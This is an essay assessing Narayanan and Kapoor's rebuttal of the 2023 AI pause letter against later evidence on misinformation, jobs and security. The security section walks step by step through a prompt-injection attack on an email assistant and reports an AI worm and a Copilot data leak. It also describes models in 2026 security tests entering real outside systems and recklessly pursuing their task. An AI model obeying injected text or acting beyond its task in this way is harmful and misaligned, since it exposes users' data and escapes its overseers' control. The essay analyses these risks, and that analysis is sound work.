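# Narayanan and Kapoor's rebuttal of the 2023 letter calling for a pause on AI training

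## What did the pause letter ask for, and who answered it?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. FLI asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4, made by OpenAI, was then the newest prominent large language model (LLM), a system that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, responded in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, with a post titled *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They argued that FLI had focused on speculative dangers instead of harms AI was already causing, that this drew attention away from those harms and helped AI companies, and that a pause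 was the wrong remedy for this technology.

Much of the dispute concerns machines that did not exist in 2023. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at almost any intellectual task, and many commercial labs had made it their goal. An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. His definition, reproduced in GreaterWrong's *Existential Risk*, covers both extinction and anything else that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life, so a permanent worldwide tyranny would count.

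### Fifteen days in March

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on a blog, described the model as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios" but performing at human level on various professional and academic tests. Two weeks later, one of the points in dispute was how much weight to give the test scores in light of that caveat.

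FLI's letter is dated 22 March but became public about a week later. FLI had distributed it under embargo, and somebody shared it on social media early. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported the news in Fortune on the morning of 29 March. Narayanan and Kapoor replied the same day, according to their newsletter's index, *AI safety*. They had only the letter's text to answer, because FLI's fuller explanation, *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), came out two days later.

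### What FLI wanted

FLI wrote that AI labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that even their creators could not understand, predict or reliably control. It also wrote that current systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", citing OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and a paper by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer.

FLI then asked four questions, and Narayanan and Kapoor built their reply around them. The first was "Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth?" The second was whether to automate away "all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones". The last two, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as one, were whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and whether to risk losing control of civilization. FLI answered that unelected tech leaders must not make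 such decisions.

The letter asked for a public and verifiable pause that included all the key actors. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which is the standard of proof in a criminal trial, and developers would have to meet it. FLI also cited OpenAI's statement that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to limit how fast their computing power grew. FLI agreed and said that point had arrived.

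The demand was narrow but loosely defined. FLI explained that it did not want to stop AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market, and that only a handful of developers could break the pause. But the letter contains no definition of "more powerful than GPT-4" and, as Kahn noted, no account of how anyone would verify compliance. FLI later proposed training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a rough measure of power, with the pause applying above a threshold it did not specify.

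The precedents FLI listed were human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research (experiments that give organisms such as viruses new or stronger abilities). In the FAQ, it added the halt to recombinant DNA experiments that biologists called before their 1975 conference at Asilomar. FLI did not cite nuclear weapons in either place, although Narayanan and Kapoor read the letter as treating AI like a nuclear risk.

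The pause was only part of the text. FLI also wanted developers to help policymakers build systems of AI governance much faster, and these were to include at least:

- new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarking and other marks of origin, so that people can tell real material from synthetic and trace leaked models
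- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for technical research on AI safety
- well-funded institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption FLI expected, especially disruption to democracy

Narayanan and Kapoor discussed none of these seven requests. The omission bears on their main charge because several of the requests concern harms that do not depend on future systems. A liability rule, for instance, could cover someone whom a 2023 chatbot had misled about a medical symptom. But FLI gave the list a single sentence and put the pause in the headline, so readers understandably took the pause for the message.

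### Who wrote it and who signed

FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several AI nonprofits. Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Mila, the Montreal institute he founded. Russell, a professor at Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. The other signatories learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign.

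Elon Musk signed the letter, and his name drew much of the press attention. FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, said Musk had no role in drafting it, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. But the Musk Foundation gave FLI about €3.5 million in 2021 and was its largest listed donor that year, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

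The number of signatures grew from just over 1,100 on 29 March to more than 1,800 by 31 March and 27,565 by 5 May, and eventually passed 30,000. Some of the early ones were fake. Before the embargo lifted, the list included Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. FLI's Anthony Aguirre confirmed to Pirate Wires that this signature and Bill Gates's were fake (*"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*). Someone had also added Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping. FLI then tightened its checks. VICE's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that some real signatories had second thoughts as well, and FLI conceded that not all of them agreed with it completely.

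The genuine signatories included more than just people who feared superintelligent machines. Nate Soares, who ran an institute devoted to that danger, signed, but so did the economist Daron Acemoglu, the privacy advocate Marc Rotenberg, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for doubting what LLMs can do. Emad Mostaque signed while running Stability AI, which was itself building large models.

### The two authors of the rebuttal

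According to the newsletter's *About us* page, Narayanan, a professor of computer science, had led a Princeton project on how companies collect personal information and had done early work showing that machine learning picks up cultural stereotypes. In November 2019 Narayanan posted the slides of a talk called "AI Snake Oil" online, claiming that much of what companies sold as AI "does not and cannot work", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Princeton University AI Snake Oil professors say generative AI hype has spiraled*. People downloaded the slides tens of thousands of times, and within two days Narayanan had 40 to 50 invitations to turn the talk into an article or a book.

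Narayanan did not feel ready to write a book, and began working on the subject with Kapoor, a doctoral student who had earlier worked at Facebook. In one of their first joint projects, they examined a series of papers in which political scientists reported that AI predicted civil wars far better than older statistical methods. They found errors in each paper that made this claim, and once they corrected the errors, the AI methods did no better than twenty-year-old methods.

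They told this story in *Introducing the AI Snake Oil book project*, a post explaining that they wanted to help readers separate real progress from hype and to ask "whether and when AI works at all". They did not think all AI was snake oil ("far from it", they wrote). Their main worry then was software that claims to predict people's behaviour, for example in criminal justice and hiring, where a system that does not work can ruin someone's life. They complained that public debate was meanwhile being distracted by topics such as whether AI is sentient.

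By March 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor were finishing their book and using their newsletter to comment on events. On 6 March, before GPT-4 came out, they argued that LLMs would not bring a tidal wave of disinformation, so they had part of their answer to FLI before its letter appeared. The newsletter is now called AI as Normal Technology and, according to Kapoor, has over 90,000 readers.

### The rebuttal in outline

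Kapoor and Narayanan agree with FLI that misinformation, the effect on labour and safety are three of the main risks of AI, but they argue that FLI chose the wrong version of each. FLI had warned of propaganda, the end of all jobs and lost control over civilization. They call these harms "speculative" and say the "real" ones are people trusting false output, companies exploiting workers and gaining power over them, and security holes in chatbots. They also reject what they call the "containment mindset", arguing that LLMs are too cheap and the know-how too widespread for anyone to hold the technology back. They propose regulating its applications through product safety and consumer protection instead. "We recognize the need to think about the long-term impact of AI," they write, but they object that "sci-fi worries" have diverted resources from pressing risks. Narayanan's remarks elsewhere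 that week were less consistent. Techdirt carried a report in which he calls FLI's questions "nonsense" and "ridiculous", along with a tweet that describes them as "valid long-term concerns" which people had repeatedly used to divert attention.

### The other critics that week

The best-known of the other critics were Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who had written a 2021 paper on the harms of LLMs known as "Stochastic Parrots". FLI had cited it as evidence for the risks of "human-competitive" AI. In a comment that Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash* reprinted, Gebru protested that the paper treats claims of human-competitive intelligence as one of the biggest harms. On 31 March the four published *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* through DAIR, a research institute for AI ethics. They shared Narayanan and Kapoor's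 complaint about hype and present harms, but they also addressed FLI's policy list. They endorsed watermarking but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the good recommendations, as Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported. Unlike the rebuttal, they also criticized FLI's philosophy, longtermism, which gives great weight to people who may live in the far future.

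Other critics had different objections. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, called the moratorium "a terrible idea" because advanced AI was already helping people in education and health care. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned for decades that superhuman AI would kill everyone, thought a six-month pause was far too little, and within about a day he called for an indefinite worldwide shutdown in *Time*. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, who recounts the letter and Yudkowsky's response in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, agreed with parts of the letter but declined to sign it. She pointed out that FLI's claim that AI was becoming human-competitive relied on Microsoft's experiments with a version of GPT-4 that outsiders could not examine.

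People soon began to describe the debate as a fight between two camps, "ethics" and "alignment", the first concerned with present harms and the second with machines that escape human control. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) traces this framing to the letter and its reception and warns against it, but finds a real disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher FLI had cited, is hard to place in either camp. Dori-Hacohen has argued that AI already in use could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war and climate change without reaching human-level intelligence.

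FLI also rejected the division. It answered "Absolutely not" to the question of whether the letter meant it was unconcerned about present harms. It named discrimination, misinformation and damage to labour among its concerns, and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and a proposed EU directive on AI liability.

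## Were they right about misinformation, jobs and security?

The rebuttal paired three "speculative" harms with three "real" ones, and more than three years of evidence now bears on them. That evidence is a better test of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that damage was already under way than of FLI's concerns. FLI was asking where AI was heading, so a harm that had not arrived by December 2026 may still arrive.

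### Misinformation

Narayanan and Kapoor took FLI's question about propaganda as a claim about disinformation, or falsehoods spread on purpose. They argued that LLMs make false stories easier to write, but that the hard part is reaching people who will believe the stories and pass them on, and an LLM doesn't provide that audience. They added that open LLMs good enough for the job had been available for a while, but nobody had yet used them in a prominent disinformation campaign.

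Narayanan and Kapoor thought the real harm was more mundane, with people trusting LLM output that is wrong. LLMs learn to produce plausible text, which may or may not be true, and people are prone to automation bias, meaning they trust an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. The news site CNET used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them. Narayanan and Kapoor also discussed a viral Twitter thread about a dog that survived because ChatGPT diagnosed it correctly. They pointed out that nobody hears about the wrong diagnoses, so we can learn little from such stories about how often the tool misleads people.

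Narayanan and Kapoor checked their view of disinformation against the 2024 elections. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's worldwide database of political content made with AI that year. They judged whether the maker of each item meant to deceive and, if so, estimated what it would have cost to make something similar without AI.

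Narayanan and Kapoor found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, had openly used a cloned voice to talk to voters, and some cases were chatbots giving wrong answers to honest questions. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making similar content without AI would have cost at most a few hundred dollars, enough to hire a voice actor or someone good with Photoshop. They also cited a News Literacy Project count in which "cheap fakes" made with ordinary editing turned up seven times as often as AI-generated content in the 2024 US election.

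The most notorious deepfake of that election was a phone call that imitated Joe Biden's voice and asked people in New Hampshire not to vote. The street magician who made it needed 20 minutes and $1, according to PolitiFact. A voice actor would have cost far more, but if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, such savings hardly matter, because cost was not what held propagandists back. The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive two of the biggest false stories of the campaign's last weeks, about people eating pets and about federal hurricane relief.

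A careful reader might not rely too heavily on the 78 cases. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the database may be missing many entries, and a deepfake that fooled everybody would not be in it. They were also checking their own prediction, and had to make judgement calls about intent. The cost of one fake is also a poor guide to the cost of a campaign, since a voice actor cannot hold ten thousand different conversations at once.

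*Generative Propaganda* (2025) explains the shortage of effective deepfakes differently. It found that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, because hiding it carries legal and reputational risks, and that whether content catches on depends largely on social context. It contrasts this with explanations, including Kapoor and Narayanan's, that stress quality, cost and distribution. If this explanation is right, the shortage in 2024 was partly due to laws and norms, which can change.

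Conversation may also persuade people more effectively than a planted video. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 LLMs. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But the researchers recruited their participants, whereas a propagandist would have to find an audience, so the experiment doesn't undermine the distribution argument. The exception is companies that run popular chatbots, which already have an audience of hundreds of millions.

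Fake accounts are more directly relevant to distribution. In a threat report covering March 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a commercial operation that ran more than 100 fake social media accounts and used Claude to decide when each should comment, like or share. An LLM was therefore doing distribution work, though none of the content went viral. Influence operations are also among the seven areas of misuse in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These reports show that propagandists use LLMs, but they are weak evidence about whether anybody changed their mind.

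The evidence on careless use is clearer. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters grade about 3,000 answers that four popular assistants gave to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20%. The answers date from mid-2025, and newer models may do better.

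Users might catch a model's errors, so an error rate alone doesn't establish automation bias. Court filings come closer to a test, because lawyers have a professional duty to check what they submit. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited six cases ChatGPT had invented. Similar filings continued despite the publicity. By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded more than 500 rulings on invented material in filings in his public database. His count includes only cases that a court noticed, and in most other settings nobody is paid to check for errors.

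Narayanan and Kapoor were right about careless use of LLMs, and the problem persists with newer models. Their view of disinformation fits what we know of the 2024 elections, but I think it is less reliable as a forecast now that LLMs can run social media accounts as well as write the posts.

### Jobs

GPT-4 was released amid much hype about its performance on human exams, such as the bar exam and the US medical licensing exam. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that tests designed for people reveal little about how useful an LLM is in the real world. They also accused FLI of "criti-hype", criticism that spreads a technology's hype, for taking OpenAI's claims about GPT-4 at face value. They doubted that AI would make all jobs obsolete and expected a "subtler" effect, a shift of power from workers to a few companies.

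They gave two examples. Companies that built text-to-image tools had used artists' work without credit or payment, and workers who filtered toxic content from ChatGPT's inputs and outputs had earned less than $2 an hour. A pause on new models would not help either group. They suggested that one way to treat artists fairly would be to tax AI companies and spend the money on the arts, though they saw little political will for it.

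AI has become much more capable since then. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of employment, cites a rise in the best AI score on a set of software engineering problems from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. By late 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics. Anyone who concluded from the rebuttal in 2023 that LLMs would remain good mainly at exams was badly wrong.

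In a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, published as *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that AI was advancing "very rapidly" in software engineering and AI research, and called it transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution. But Narayanan still thinks the public misreads rising benchmark scores as a sign that AI is about to take everyone's job. Narayanan said "maybe that will happen," but argued that factors other than capability also determine whether businesses can put a system to use.

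Programming is a good place to look for those factors because LLMs are so strong at it. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, check it and find users who want it. These findings support the distinction between test scores and usefulness, although a 30% increase in releases is still substantial.

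#### The decline in hiring

Payroll records do not show AI ending jobs in general. Brynjolfsson and colleagues examined records from ADP, a large American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at firms that were in the data for the whole period from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by LLMs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%.

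Workers aged 22 to 25 fared differently. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81), compared with 15% a year earlier. Most of the shortfall came from firms hiring fewer young people, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them.

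Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to know whether AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, although a general slump in those occupations should have hurt them too.

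In France, too, permanent hiring of young people fell more in occupations exposed to AI, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI*, a post for the Banque de France in October 2026. By March 2026, such hiring was down 28% among people aged 21 to 29 in the most exposed occupations, against 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. But young people were also leaving permanent jobs less often, with departures down 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least. When fewer people leave, firms have fewer vacancies to fill, so part of the fall in hiring may not reflect job losses. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

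Canadian researchers disagree about how much AI has affected employment. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a study for Statistics Canada, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, both in occupations exposed to AI and in those that were not. They could not separate any effect of AI from the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid demographic change and trade tensions with the United States. A later Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI had caused weaker hiring of young people, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026).

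Economists at the Bank of Canada, however, found that unemployed people in occupations highly exposed to AI were having more trouble finding work, while workers in exposed and unexposed occupations lost or left their jobs at about the same rate. The Logic reported that the estimated gap in job-finding between the most and least exposed workers had widened from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025. The bank's researchers cautioned that this did not show AI was the only cause.

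Where researchers do find an effect, it is mostly in hiring. This is neither the end of all jobs nor the exploitation of people in work that Narayanan and Kapoor described. It does fit their broader worry about power, because a young person with fewer openings has less leverage over an employer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have so far seen the adjustment in employment rather than in base salaries.

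#### Payment for creators

The complaint about artists became the subject of many lawsuits. In the largest payout so far, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 a book, to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated copies. A court gave final approval in July 2026. The payment came through copyright law, without either a pause or the tax that Narayanan and Kapoor had suggested.

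But Anthropic was paying for having pirated books. The judge had already ruled that training an LLM on lawfully acquired books was fair use, an exception to copyright that requires no payment. The settlement therefore gave writers and artists no general right to payment when a company trains on their work, and the lack of such payment was the complaint in 2023.

I think Narayanan and Kapoor have had the stronger argument on jobs so far, mainly because employment has held up while AI capabilities have grown rapidly. They were also right about creators. Their confidence in calling mass automation "speculative" looks less justified, since the American data on young workers may show an early sign of it.

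### Security

Narayanan and Kapoor responded to FLI's questions about nonhuman minds and loss of control by pointing to a weakness in the chatbots people were already using. Users had found that clever wording could get almost any chatbot to reveal confidential details about itself. Narayanan and Kapoor warned that this weakness would become more dangerous once companies connected LLMs to email, files and other software. An attacker could then use someone's AI assistant to steal personal data or shut down systems. The two also foresaw worms, programs that copy themselves from one victim to the next, spreading through LLMs.

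The main technique behind these attacks is prompt injection, which means planting text in what an LLM reads so that it follows an attacker's instructions. With an email assistant, it works roughly like this:

1. A developer gives the LLM its instructions, for example to summarize the user's new messages, along with permission to search the mailbox and send replies.
2. An attacker sends the user an email that contains a request addressed to the LLM, perhaps in lettering too faint for a person to notice.
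3. The assistant fetches the email, and the LLM receives the developer's instructions and the attacker's text together, as one stream of words.
4. The LLM has no reliable way to tell which words are commands and which are only material to summarize, so it may carry out the attacker's request.
5. Because the assistant can search and send mail, the attacker may end up with the user's private messages.

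Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the security risk did not require "a leap in the capabilities of the models". An LLM only has to follow instructions written in ordinary language, which is also what makes it useful. The damage depends on what the developer has connected it to. A chatbot that can only produce text might say something embarrassing, but one with access to a company's files can leak them.

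Their security warnings proved accurate. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built a worm that spread between AI email assistants in a test environment (*Here Comes the AI Worm*, 2024). In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, leak a company's internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

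Fixing single flaws is easier than fixing the underlying weakness. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adapting their attacks to each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although earlier tests of most of them had reported success rates near zero. In December 2025 OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and wrote that it was unlikely ever to be fully "solved". Developers in 2026 still work mainly on limiting the damage, for instance by restricting what an assistant can do or having it ask the user before it sends anything.

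More capable models have since created a different kind of problem. In 2026, several of them entered real outside systems during security tests, as Anthropic described for its own models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The tests were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. That mistake is an ordinary security failure of the sort Narayanan and Kapoor wanted people to take seriously, rather than one of the "sci-fi worries."

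But no attacker had tricked the models. Anthropic concluded that they had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had recklessly pursued their assigned task. This is a small example of what FLI meant by systems that their creators cannot reliably control. The attacks also did require a leap in capability, since GPT-4 could not have kept one up for ten hours or more, as these models did. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their task or were trying to evade oversight, so the incidents are far from a case of machines replacing us.

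Narayanan and Kapoor were more clearly right about prompt injection than about anything else in the three pairs. But they treated security and loss of control as rival concerns, which has aged badly. By 2026, engineers investigating a single incident had to deal with both.

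## Did the letter draw attention from present harms and help the AI companies?

Narayanan and Kapoor set present dangers against future ones partly because they thought attention and money given to one would be taken from the other. In their AI Snake Oil post, they also argued that FLI was helping the companies it wanted to restrain by exaggerating what their products could do. Either claim could be true without the other, and they need different evidence.

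The claim that the letter distracted from AI's present harms is true only if worry about extinction takes attention from those harms rather than from some unrelated topic. That worry could also increase attention to present harms, if a scare about one danger of a technology makes people more alert to the rest. Even if money or attention did move, that would be a loss only if it would have done more good where it was.

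Narayanan and Kapoor accused the letter of criti-hype. The charge is true only if FLI overstated AI's power and the companies gained something from the exaggeration, such as customers, investors, friendlier rules or an excuse for secrecy.

### The replies from FLI's side

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered in its FAQ that present and future harms are "not mutually exclusive challenges". That is true, but it doesn't fully meet the objection, since someone can care about both problems and have the resources to work on only one. FLI's record is a better answer. For example, it had supported the US Federal Trade Commission's action against misleading claims about AI, the kind of consumer protection Narayanan and Kapoor favour.

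The signatories had mixed reasons. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, emailed 143 early signatories, heard back from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn about. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed despite having "disagreed with almost every line". Most wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Narayanan and Kapoor share several of the signatories' worries, which included misinformation, lost jobs, unhealthy attachment to chatbots and the growing power of a few companies.

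The interviewed signatories were a small group of volunteers, and newspaper readers saw the letter rather than the reasons for signing it. Still, many of these signatories were trying to draw attention to present harms, which fits poorly with Narayanan's tweet in Techdirt about people diverting attention.

Few people seem to have answered the rebuttal directly. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* (2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Narayanan's summary of the rebuttal and mocked it in a sentence, without engaging with the argument. Mowshowitz, who worries mainly about extinction, had the opposite complaint about the letter. He was glad FLI had published it, but wished it had not mixed propaganda and jobs with the survival of humanity, because the problems need very different solutions. He also predicted that few people who cared about near-term harms would accept the "peace offering".

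### How much attention does extinction deserve?

The claim that the letter distracted from present harms rests on a judgement about which dangers should come first. Two months after the letter, AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) defended that judgement in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replying that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important.

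Lazar and colleagues argued that if the signatories believed existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. If the signatories instead thought that runaway AI was some way off and needed a scientific advance nobody could foresee, they argued, they should give more weight to harms already under way. Lazar and colleagues suspected that most signatories held the second view. They added that a malicious or reckless person using AI could probably do whatever a rogue AI might do, and do it much earlier. They also doubted that a society that had failed to deal with present risks would manage future ones.

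A position between these two is that a danger can be years away and still need work now, if that work takes years. Lazar and colleagues partly allowed for this, since they wanted governments to take concrete steps against risks that had not yet materialized. Their argument has also weakened as AI has advanced.

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) drew on risk management to criticize an editorial in the journal Nature that had urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He did not mention Narayanan and Kapoor. He argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. His main example is the Space Shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make the seals on its booster rockets fail. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of disaster of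 1 in 100,000, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards put it at about 1 in 100.

Seven people died on Challenger, and an existential catastrophe could kill eight billion, so Price looks for a stricter standard. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he offers this as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that could wipe out our species. By that standard, someone has to be extraordinarily sure of being right to set the danger aside, but not to ask others to take it seriously. Price anticipates the objection that nobody knows the real probabilities, and replies that risk managers always have to work with rough and contested estimates because doing nothing is also a choice.

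#### The case against the probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor pressed that objection in their own essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). A forecaster, they argue, can justify a probability in only three ways:

- Induction, or counting similar events in the past, as insurers do with car accidents. Nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened.
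- Deduction from a reliable theory, as scientists do for asteroid impacts. Nobody has such a theory of how technology and its governance will develop.
- Personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

In a forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster with a strong record put it at 0.38%. The participants argued for months, and few changed their minds.

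A good track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But the two would agree on nearly everything else, so their overall scores would be almost the same. Under one common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which was better.

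A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus defended such estimates in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, partly because forecasts let us track who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor agree about progress, where results come in regularly, but object that we can infer little about extinction from someone's skill at forecasting progress.

The essay is a good answer to people who base a policy on a probability alone. James Koppel, a signatory whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, argued that if powerful AI had even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind, we should not pursue it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal hell outweighs everything else. They think a government that limits people's freedom owes them a better reason than a guess.

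It doesn't answer Price, though. He only needs there to be no good grounds for calling the risk negligible, and unreliable estimates can't supply such grounds. Even if the forecasters' 0.38% were a thousand times too high, the risk would be about 1 in 260,000, which is still 38 times the aviation figure. The comparison is loose, because the forecast covers most of a century and the aviation figure covers a single flight, but it gives an idea of how sure a sceptic would have to be to call the risk negligible.

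The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Price asks whether to take a danger seriously, while Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether it justifies restricting AI development. They recommend that governments adopt policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible, which Price could accept. But they also predict that restrictions would probably increase existential risk, and a reader of the essay asked how they could be confident of this if the risk is so hard to estimate. Their argument also makes the rebuttal's phrase "fever dreams about AGI" difficult to defend, since someone who cannot estimate a risk has no good basis for dismissing it.

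### Do people worry less about present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three survey experiments between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants were all American except for 1,500 British people in Study 2.

Some participants read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as an existential threat. Others read about AI's immediate harms or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. Not every study used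 all three measures.

The existential headlines raised concern about existential risk, increasing ratings of AI's capability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in Studies 1 and 3. If the distraction claim were true of public opinion, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. The table gives the headlines' effect on those ratings, compared with the control group.

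| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as large as the one observed if there is no real effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs upward because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance.

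Only one result points towards distraction. In Study 2, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The main reason to doubt this result is that the effect did not appear again in Study 3, which was larger, although Study 3 was not an exact repeat because it had no British participants. The adjusted p-value in Study 2 was also 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, but such a small difference is a weak reason to ignore the result.

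In Study 3, which compared all the ratings directly, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read. This is fairly strong evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget present harms. But participants can give every danger a high rating, while legislators have limited time and foundations have limited money, so work on existential risks could still take resources away from present harms.

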